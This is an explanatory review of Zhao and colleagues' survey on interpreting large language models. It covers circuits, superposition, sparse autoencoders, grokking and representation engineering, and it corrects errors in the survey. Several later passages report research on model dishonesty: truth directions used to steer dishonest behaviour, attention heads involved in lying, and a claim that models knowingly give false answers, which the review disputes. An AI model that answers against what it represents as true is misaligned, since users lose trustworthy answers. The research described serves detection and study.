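# Mengnan Du and Co-authors on a Holistic View of How Large Language Models Work

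## The paper, its three versions and its argument

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, and developers do not write the rules it follows. Nobody can tell how the model will behave just by looking at those numbers. Interpretability research, which many authors also call explainability, tries to explain the model's behaviour in terms people can follow.

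Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, proposed explaining these models from two sides. In mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up side, researchers take a trained network apart and work out what each part computes. In representation engineering, the top-down side, they look for directions in the network's internal activity that stand for a concept or behaviour, such as honesty, and use them to read or change the model. Zhao and colleagues called the combination holistic interpretability and hoped it would help with alignment, the effort to make models act in accordance with human values. Their paper is a review without experiments of its own, so it contributes by selecting and arranging other people's results.

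The first author, Haiyan Zhao, is a doctoral student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology who works with the last author, Mengnan Du. The first version has two other authors, Fan Yang of Wake Forest University and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard. The four make the argument jointly, so it would be a mistake to credit it to Du or any other one of them alone.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

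Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each computing a score for each pair of tokens. In a simplified form of the notation in *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the score for tokens i and j depends on the product (xᵢQ)·(xⱼK), where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' vectors and Q and K are matrices that the model learned in training. A high score means that the head moves a lot of information from token j to token i. Two more matrices determine what that information is.

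The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix U, applies a simple non-linear function σ to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix V, giving σ(xU)V. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they work on. If x is the vector going in and f(x) is what the part computes, the vector coming out is x + f(x). Each token therefore has a running total, called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling steps, the vector at the end is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the parts. A last matrix turns that vector into a probability for each possible next token.

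The matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The vectors, scores and neuron values are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. The sum x + f(x) roughly illustrates the paper's two approaches. Researchers working bottom-up study what each added term does and which weights produce it, while those working top-down study what the running total contains.

### One preprint with two titles, and a journal version

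In April 2024 Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the paper as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* and added Bo Shen, also of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, as an author. They submitted both versions to the same entry on the preprint server arXiv, the first on 16 February and the second on 15 April, but the different titles make it easy to cite them as two papers. In July 2025 the page *Haiyan Zhao 0003* in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, still listed that entry with the February title and its four authors.

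The February version opens with alignment. Its two main sections each cover one of the two methods and its applications to alignment, and a shorter section compares the methods. Zhao and colleagues organised the April version around three questions instead: how the model's components hold knowledge, what its intermediate representations encode, and how the ability to generalise arises during training. The February version had covered training under the bottom-up view, including grokking, a sudden late rise in accuracy on unseen data. The April version also adds sections on model editing (changing what a model states by altering specific weights or representations) and on pruning (removing parts of a model to reduce the computing resources it needs). Alignment comes after both, as the last of three uses.

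The April version drops the word "holistic" from the title and the abstract. It moves the comparison of the two views and the case for mechanistic interpretability over older methods, almost unchanged, into an appendix. These pieces of the February argument remain, but the April version no longer builds on them, and only the February version argues for combining the views. The April conclusion describes the progress so far in editing, pruning and alignment as "relatively modest".

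The journal version, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Models Work* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *SIGKDD Explorations* in December 2025 (volume 27, issue 2, pages 79 to 87). It lists Ali Payani as a sixth author, and its subtitle changed from "An Explainability Perspective" to "An Interpretability Perspective". The new subtitle does not necessarily mean the subject changed, since *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey from the same group, used the two terms interchangeably.

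### The February argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument of the February version runs like this:

1. Aligning a language model requires knowledge of its inner mechanisms.
2. Feature attribution, which scores the words of an input by their effect on the output, cannot supply that knowledge.
3. Mechanistic interpretability supplies it at the micro-scale of neurons and circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a computation together), and representation engineering supplies it at the macro-scale of whole representations.
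4. Researchers therefore need both.

Zhao and colleagues assert the need to understand models' inner workings more than they argue for it. They list toxicity, unfairness, dishonesty and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and infer that alignment requires a deeper understanding of models. Yet developers already reduce such faults by training models on people's ratings of their answers, which doesn't require knowing how the models work inside. Zhao and colleagues give a better reason in their 2023 survey, where they warn that human feedback is becoming less effective at governing alignment as systems grow, and suggest that audits with explanation tools could supplement it. This supports using interpretability in alignment but doesn't show that alignment is impossible without it.

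The argument from two scales to a need for both is also incomplete. According to the February text, zooming into a model's micro-level mechanics "enables deeper comprehension of their macro-level behaviors". If this were always true, a finished bottom-up account would make the top-down one unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues report a practical reason for using both later, among the research challenges. Researchers can explain "much less than a third" of the parameters, mostly in attention heads, while the MLP layers remain hard to understand. Because the bottom-up account is so incomplete, a method that works directly on representations is useful now, whether or not it stays necessary.

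### Four contrasts with older methods

To mark off mechanistic interpretability from the rest of the field, Zhao and colleagues draw four contrasts.

- **Global versus local.** A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a global explanation concerns how the model works overall. The authors count feature attribution as local and mechanistic interpretability as global.
- **Post-hoc versus intrinsic.** Post-hoc analysis starts from a finished model. The alternative is to design a model so that people can read its workings from the start. Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc.
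- **Model-specific versus model-agnostic.** LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, work on any model. Mechanistic interpretability needs tailoring to each one.
- **White-box versus black-box.** LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability requires access to weights and activations.

The contrasts fit LIME and SHAP better than they fit feature attribution as a whole. Both methods are post-hoc, so the second contrast separates mechanistic interpretability only from models that are readable by design. Some attribution methods are white-box. Gradient methods, for example, need derivatives from inside the model, so Wu and colleagues had to compute their scores on the open model Vicuna-7B as a stand-in when they wanted to analyse ChatGPT's answers. The distinction between global and local is not strict either. Researchers often establish what a component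 does by altering it and watching a particular output, so Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a component's score relative to the output for a given input.

None of the four contrasts separates the paper's two views from each other, either. Zhao and colleagues also classify representation engineering as post-hoc, global and white-box. Scale is the only difference they name that can support the holistic argument.

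### Whether feature attribution is obsolete

The simplest form of feature attribution removes a word and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. The score of word n is p(y | x) − p(y | x without word n), where x is the prompt and y the answer. Gradient methods use derivatives to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each word, without removing any. LIME fits a simple linear model to the large model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. SHAP uses a method from game theory that treats the words as players in a team and averages what each one adds to every possible subset of the others.

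There are good reasons to think such scores are insufficient for language models. Computing them can take many runs of the model. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing one word at a time from a prompt of N words takes on the order of N runs, and that SHAP takes on the order of 2 to the power N, which is over a million for a prompt of twenty words. A model can also express the same judgement in many different sentences, so a score for the exact wording of its summary of a film review does not identify which words led the model to treat the review as positive. Much of the knowledge a model uses is stored in its weights, and scores for the words of a prompt cannot locate it. In the 2023 survey, Zhao and colleagues added that explanations of single examples mean less when a model relies on general reasoning abilities.

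Zhao and colleagues go further in the February version, writing that language models have moved from pattern recognition to "complex, human-like cognition" and that this makes traditional explanation methods "obsolete and less competent". They kept the sentence in an appendix to the April version, but in its limitations section they grant that three older families of methods may add something their two views miss: concept-based explanations (which score the influence of ideas that people define in advance), example-based explanations (which identify telling inputs or training examples) and counterfactual explanations (which show what change to the input would change the output).

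The group's own survey had already reported a success for one of these families, example-based explanations. Researchers at Anthropic had scaled up influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an output, to a model with 52 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues report that the influential passages matched the reasoning behind a query better in larger models, while in smaller ones they were often unrelated to it in meaning. This contradicts the February claim that models' growing ability has overtaken methods including example-based explanations.

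*Usable XAI* appeared in March 2024, between the two preprint versions, and Zhao, Yang and Du are among its authors. It covers what explanation methods can still do for language models. Wu and colleagues find that methods based on removing words or on gradients extend fairly easily to generated text, but methods like LIME, which need a simple substitute for the model, do not. They also apply attribution to two tasks.

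In one experiment, Vicuna-7B answered questions that depend on several sentences of a paragraph. Wu and colleagues used attribution scores to pick out the sentences that mattered most to each answer, then trained a small classifier to predict from those sentences and the answer whether the answer was right. The classifier reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 64.1 out of 100. It scored 56.9 when given the full paragraph and 67.6 when given the sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant, while random guessing scored 49.6. Attribution therefore provided much of the benefit of human annotation.

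The other task was to detect hallucinations in ChatGPT's answers. Wu and colleagues expected a model that invents things to respond strongly to the command in a prompt ("tell me a story") and weakly to its subject, so they averaged the attribution scores over each part of speech and trained a classifier on the averages. It reached an F1 of 81.4, close to the 82.6 of FacTool, a checker that runs on the much larger GPT-4. This result is weaker than it looks, because a program that flagged every answer would have scored about 94. Random guessing had a precision of 88.4%, which implies that close to nine in ten of the test answers contained hallucinations. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the attribution classifier correctly cleared only about two in five of the answers without hallucinations, against about three in four for FacTool. These rates are rough because the test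 set held only about fifteen such answers.

"Obsolete" is thus too strong, but the February argument requires only the weaker claim that feature attribution cannot reveal mechanisms by itself, which is still true. If older methods still contribute something, however, the two views may both be useful without making up a complete account, and "holistic" is a stronger word than the argument supports.

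Lakkaraju later co-wrote a paper with Zhang and colleagues that classifies methods differently, by whether they trace an output back to the input features, the training data or the model's components. They show that the same techniques recur in all three groups. For example, a researcher can delete a word, retrain the model without one training example, or disable one attention head, and in each case compare the output before and after. *Explain AI Models*, a tutorial at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, used the same three groups.

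In this scheme, mechanistic interpretability covers the components, and feature attribution has equal standing with it. Representation engineering is not treated as a separate kind of explanation, but steering, its practical side, appears among the applications. Training data has its own branch, whereas the February version left it outside its two views except for the study of training dynamics. Zhang and colleagues also want a more holistic analysis, and they give an example of why one branch is not enough. Scores for input words may show no reliance on a sensitive attribute such as gender, even though a set of neurons encodes a biased pattern. They leave to future research how to combine the three kinds of evidence and what to conclude when the evidence conflicts.

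## The bottom-up view: neurons, circuits and training

To analyze a network, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore prefer to work with features, the properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script".

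### Superposition and its rivals

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network compresses five feature values x into two numbers, h = Wx, and then estimates the original five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b holds a constant for each output (the bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

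Two dimensions can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. If the features are active most of the time, the trained network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. If all five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network stores all of them, and their directions form a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the rest. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero. A bias of −0.31 also brings the two neighbours to zero, but it reduces feature 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors can make up for that reduction. Elhage and colleagues found both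 adjustments in their trained networks, though the negative bias was slight.

The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each of their outputs falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After a bias of −0.31, the output shows only feature 2, which is not active. Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 2% of inputs. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 81%.

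Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise in at least two other ways.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that polysemantic neurons can arise by chance even in a network with plenty of neurons. The random weights at the start of training may tie two features most strongly to the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity can then preserve the overlap. Such coincidences are common. If each of 100 features settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron on average. Lecomte and colleagues propose this as a cause in addition to superposition, and both may operate in the same network.

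Bricken and colleagues give the training objective as another cause. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron switches on only for feature A, the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

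The April version of the paper misreports this result. Zhao and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues for the view that a purely monosemantic model, in which each neuron has one meaning, is infeasible because of "unmanageable loss". Bricken and colleagues had at first expected such a model to be possible but perform much worse. They abandoned the idea because networks they trained without superposition still had polysemantic neurons.

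The right remedy depends on the cause, which researchers cannot identify from a list of what each neuron responds to. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), to show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, researchers have to recover that many features from its activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations to recover such features. It approximates an activation vector x as

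x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The encoder computes all the fᵢ at once as ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), where Wₑ and bₑ are learned weights and biases. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one input. A larger λ gives sparser features but a less accurate reconstruction.

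Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. No single neuron responds in the same way, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the model uses the feature. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, with a different random start, found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

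Both preprint versions describe this study, and both contain errors about it:

- **Size.** Both put the largest autoencoder at 13,100 features, a tenth of the true number.
- **Citation.** In the February version, Zhao and colleagues credit the experiment to a 2021 paper by Bricken and Pehlevan on attention and memory. The April version cites the right work.
- **Origin of the features.** The April version describes dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, as one "where features are predefined", and says that its success depends on how comprehensive the predefined dictionary is. In fact researchers choose only the number of features, and training finds the directions. The February version had this right. It said that the features were known in advance only in an earlier test by Sharkey and colleagues, who used artificial data to check whether the method could recover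 them.

The last error hides the method's main attraction, its ability to find features nobody thought to look for. The autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while the one with 4,096 features had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

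The same example raises a difficulty, because the number of base64 features depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues suspect that smaller dictionaries summarise a larger set of true features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) is less reassuring. It shows mathematically that an autoencoder, though meant to separate mixed meanings, can itself learn polysemantic features when the underlying features often occur together, because training has to balance accuracy against sparsity.

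The features also leave part of the layer unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. With one of the autoencoders that had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers warn against reading these numbers as the share of the layer that people understand, because some features have no clear interpretation and the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare ones.

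### Attention circuits and induction heads

Researchers also study how features and neurons combine into circuits. The idea came from image models, where researchers traced how edge detectors feed into curve detectors. In transformers, the best-known circuits are in the attention heads.

A head's score for tokens i and j, (xᵢQ)·(xⱼK), equals xᵢQKᵀxⱼᵀ, so Q and K matter only through their product. This product, which researchers call the query-key (QK) circuit, determines where the head moves information from. The head's other two matrices, W_V and W_O, also act as a single product, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head moves. It turns the source token's vector into xⱼW_VW_O, which the head adds to the residual stream of token i in proportion to the score. In the April version, Zhao and colleagues write that the OV circuit governs how the "current token" affects the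 output, but it acts on the token that the head reads from, which is usually an earlier one.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "A B … A", it raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a head in an earlier layer reads from the token just before it and adds to B's residual stream the information that A came before.
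2. At the second A, the QK circuit of the induction head, in a later layer, gives a high score to any position whose residual stream holds the information "A came before". That position is B.
3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies B to the current position, which makes B a more likely next token.

In the February version, Zhao and colleagues describe an induction head as made of a "query head" and a "key head", both from the previous layer. Separate query and key heads don't exist, since every head has its own query and key matrices, and the induction head is in the later layer. The April version correctly describes one earlier head and one induction head, and gives the rule for predicting B. However, it still attributes the pattern matching to the earlier head, when the induction head's QK circuit does this.

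Zhao and colleagues present induction heads as a likely basis of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They write that several studies have demonstrated a causal link. The main study they cite, by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, had strong causal evidence only for small attention-only models, and its evidence for larger models with MLPs was correlational.

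Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested the link in 12 language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. Disabling the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than disabling the induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step towards the mechanism that matters more. The April version discusses function vectors in its section on representations but does not connect them to induction heads.

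### Grokking

The paper's main example of how mechanisms form during training is grokking, the late jump in accuracy on new data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer when it groks.

They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 7 + 109 = 116, which gives 3. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

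The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it works in three steps:

1. The embedding (the table of starting vectors) turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) for each possible answer c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

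The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their results. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its total ends up well below the right answer's.

Several tests support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else improved it by 70%. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure separately how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training data without them. The two measures divided training into three phases:

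- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network comes to depend more and more on the five frequencies, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changes.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised solution disappears, and accuracy on new pairs jumps.

The sudden jump thus follows thousands of epochs of gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, a constraint that favours simpler solutions.

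Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, dispute that this is the general cause. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It still grokked, and the overall size of its weights (the weight norm) grew during training.

They attribute grokking to a delay in learning features. Early in training a network can be "lazy", meaning it behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. It can fit the training data this way, but it will fail on new data if those features suit the task badly. Later the network enters a "rich" phase, in which its features change to fit the task. Grokking also requires a dataset of intermediate size, large enough for the network to generalise eventually but too small for it to do so immediately.

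Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant keeps the network lazy for longer. When they adjusted only this constant in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' study, grokking disappeared. Large starting weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why earlier researchers linked grokking to the weight norm.

The two results are compatible if weight decay is one way to push a network out of the lazy phase. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the transition, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear. Zhao and colleagues handle this dispute well by reporting the counterexample and treating the importance of regularisation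 as an open question. They also warn that most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, and it remains uncertain how much applies to language models.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Zhao and colleagues estimate that researchers can explain much less than a third of a model's parameters. They give no calculation, but the third seems to come from attention's share of the weights in a standard transformer layer. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the four attention matrices have d² weights each, or 4d² in total. The MLP expands the vector to 4d numbers and then reduces it to d again, which takes 8d² weights. Attention therefore has 4d² of the layer's 12d² weights, or a third. The explanations mostly concern attention heads, and only some of those, so the explained share must be smaller.

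Attention's share of the weights is lower still in many newer models. Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in April 2024, has d = 4,096. Each group of four heads uses the same key and value matrices, which reduces attention to 2.5d² weights per layer. The MLP has three matrices instead of two and takes 10.5d², so attention's share is 2.5/13, or about 19%. The share is even lower in many of the largest open models, because they replace each MLP with a large set of alternative MLPs and use only a few of them for each token.

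These figures are an upper limit on what an account of attention alone could cover, and they do not measure understanding. A few weights may matter a great deal to one behaviour while many others matter very little. The MLP can sometimes be explained too, since Nanda and colleagues explained most of the neurons in the MLP they studied.

Researchers also have no correct answer to check a proposed circuit against. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual test, disabling a component and observing the output, has no standard form and doesn't scale well. They add that networks trained on the same simple task can learn different circuits. Modular addition is again the example. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that simple MLP networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56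 for addition modulo 113), while transformers use only a few. The paper proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. If so, part of the disagreement comes from describing the networks in too much detail.

Without a correct answer to check against, researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings are already known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating those descriptions. It lists such test networks and shared benchmarks among the ways to validate. Success on a test network is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works on a large language model.

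Circuit tracing has since extended this kind of analysis to commercial models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's MLP layers with sparse features similar to those of an autoencoder. They drew a graph of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which tested the proposed circuit causally in the model itself. However, the team found such graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

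The method explains what passes through the MLPs and takes the attention scores as given, the reverse of the situation that Zhao and colleagues described. Each graph also covers only one prompt, whereas their paper presents mechanistic interpretability as a global form of explanation. Superposition is one obstacle to a global account. Features with overlapping directions have small connections even when they are unrelated, and a map of the whole model would include all of these connections. A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that global analysis may depend on whether researchers can safely ignore them.

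## The top-down view, and whether the two views fit together

Zhao and colleagues took the label "top-down" from *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), who used it to distinguish their approach from mechanistic interpretability. The contrast comes from cognitive neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view explains thought by connections between individual neurons, arranged in circuits, and the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues matched mechanistic interpretability to the first view and offered representation engineering as the missing counterpart of the second.

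They also thought circuits were unlikely ever to explain a network fully, because networks with residual connections often keep working after researchers remove a whole layer. They called this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account, but the evidence is weaker than they suggested. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one leaves the other layers' contributions in place, and other circuits may do the removed layer's job.

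In an appendix, though, Zou and colleagues ask for research from both the top down and the bottom up, with "staircases" between the levels. So the central idea of holistic interpretability had already appeared four months before the February version.

### Probes, concept vectors and steering

Top-down methods usually start from two sets of texts, one with a concept and one without. Researchers record the model's activations on each set, written h⁺ and h⁻. They can then find a direction for the concept in several ways.

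A linear probe is a classifier that computes p = σ(w·h + b), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for texts with the concept and low for the others. A difference-in-means vector, v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), needs no training. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

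Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two texts with the concept give (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two texts without it give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference is v = (2, 0). Adding v to (0, 1) gives (2, 1), which is the activation of the first text with the concept.

Training a probe would give a different direction. The first number alone doesn't separate the groups, because it is 2 in both (2, 1) and (2, 3). The weights w = (1, −1) do separate them, since subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both texts with the concept and −1 for both without. The second number has the same average in both groups, but subtracting it cancels variation that the two numbers share. This makes w better for detecting the concept but worse for steering. Adding w to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which the probe classifies as having the concept, even though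 the second number isn't 0 in any of the examples.

Zou and colleagues mostly used a third method. They asked the model about the amount of a concept in each text, recorded the activation at the last token, and took the differences between pairs of these activations. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This step needed no labels, and between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. To suppress a concept, they removed the part of the activation h that lies along the concept's direction v: h′ = h − (h·v/|v|²)v. In the example above, this turns (4, 3) into (0, 3).

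A fixed vector pushes every input the same way. Zou and colleagues got much stronger control by running each input with two opposing prompts and using the difference between the activations, though this takes more computation. They called finding a direction "reading" and using it "control". The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the field in the same two steps.

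### Why a successful probe is not enough

A successful probe shows that researchers can recover some information from an activation, but the model may not use that information. If the later layers in the two-number example read only the second number, the probe w still classifies every text correctly, but the concept has no effect on the output.

Researchers can test for this by changing the activation and watching the output, but the test is less informative if the direction they add changes more than the concept. Adding v changes only the first number, so the output stays the same, and they would rightly conclude that the model does not use this direction. Adding w also changes the second number, which may change the output and wrongly suggest that the model uses the concept.

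Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence. Reading a concept establishes a correlation. Strengthening or suppressing the concept's direction tests for a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient. By this standard, Zhao and colleagues overstate when they write in the February version that visualising representations gives "causal insights", because a picture of activations can only show a correlation.

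Research on the board game Othello included both kinds of test. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on sequences of moves, and non-linear probes recovered the state of the board from its activations. Zou and colleagues note that Li's team also edited the activations, which changed the model's behaviour. In the April version, Zhao and colleagues report the probes but leave out the edits, which are the stronger evidence. They do report a follow-up in which linear probes also worked once researchers described the board differently at each move. So a linear probe may fail even when the information is there, because the researchers chose the wrong description of it.

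### Truth, space and time

Zhao and colleagues rely heavily on two 2023 studies that Max Tegmark co-wrote for their claims about knowledge in representations. In one, Samuel Marks and Tegmark made their own datasets of true and false statements, recorded a model's residual stream on them and applied PCA. Zhao and colleagues report that the results showed a clear linear structure, and that Marks and Tegmark could use the truth directions to influence dishonest behaviour locally.

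PCA isn't given labels for which statements are true, so the separation can't come from fitting a classifier to them. The separation does depend on the choice of statements, because PCA finds whatever varies most. Zou and colleagues had this problem in a small fraction of their runs, which did much worse than average when the randomly chosen examples happened to differ in some superficial way that the first component picked up.

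Zou and colleagues ran their own truth experiments on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Normally the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. They instead chose the option that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, and repeated this with directions from three small sets of examples. For comparison, they also asked the model to rate in words how truthful each option was.

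| Model (LLaMA-2-Chat) | Most probable option | Model's own rating | Truthfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Most of the improvement over the standard score came from simply asking about truth in the two larger models, and from reading the model's activations in the smallest. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers they know to be false, and call this dishonesty. The numbers don't establish that, since a model may rank a misconception first because people often write it, without drawing on whatever it represents about truth.

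In the other study, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of space and time. If a model represents space linearly, weighted sums of an activation's numbers give a place's coordinates, for example latitude ≈ w₁·h + b₁ and longitude ≈ w₂·h + b₂. According to Zhao and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark found such representations at several levels of geographical detail. The quality of the representations peaked by about halfway through the layers, and larger models had more precise ones. Gurnee and Tegmark also used interventions to identify individual neurons that encode coordinates and time. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, but it does not show that a model uses these representations when it answers a question about geography.

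*Exploring Concept Depth*, which Haiyan Zhao also co-wrote, with Mingyu Jin and others, examines where a model's layers hold different concepts. Simple concepts appear in early layers, and complex ones are clear only in deeper layers. Zhao and colleagues say concepts are "learned" at different depths, but the models have already been trained, so the result is about how many layers an input must pass through before a concept becomes easy to read.

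No single depth is best. Representations of space and time peak by the middle layers, and function vectors have almost no effect when researchers take them from the deepest layers. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has explained why the middle layers perform so well.

### Methods that belong to both sides

Several methods in the February version could fit under either view, which should not happen if the two views were separate approaches that complement each other.

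| Method | Side in the February version | Reason to put it on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Bottom-up | They decompose whole activation vectors |
| The search for attention heads involved in lying | Bottom-up | It starts from a concept and uses probes |
| Analysis of how MLP layers promote certain words | Top-down | It explains what a component does |

The classification of probes has changed. In the February version, they are the basic tool of representation engineering, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also treats probing representations for concepts as top-down. But *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a later paper from Zhao and Du's group, classifies both probes and sparse autoencoders as bottom-up and reserves "top-down" for methods that describe an activation directly in words.

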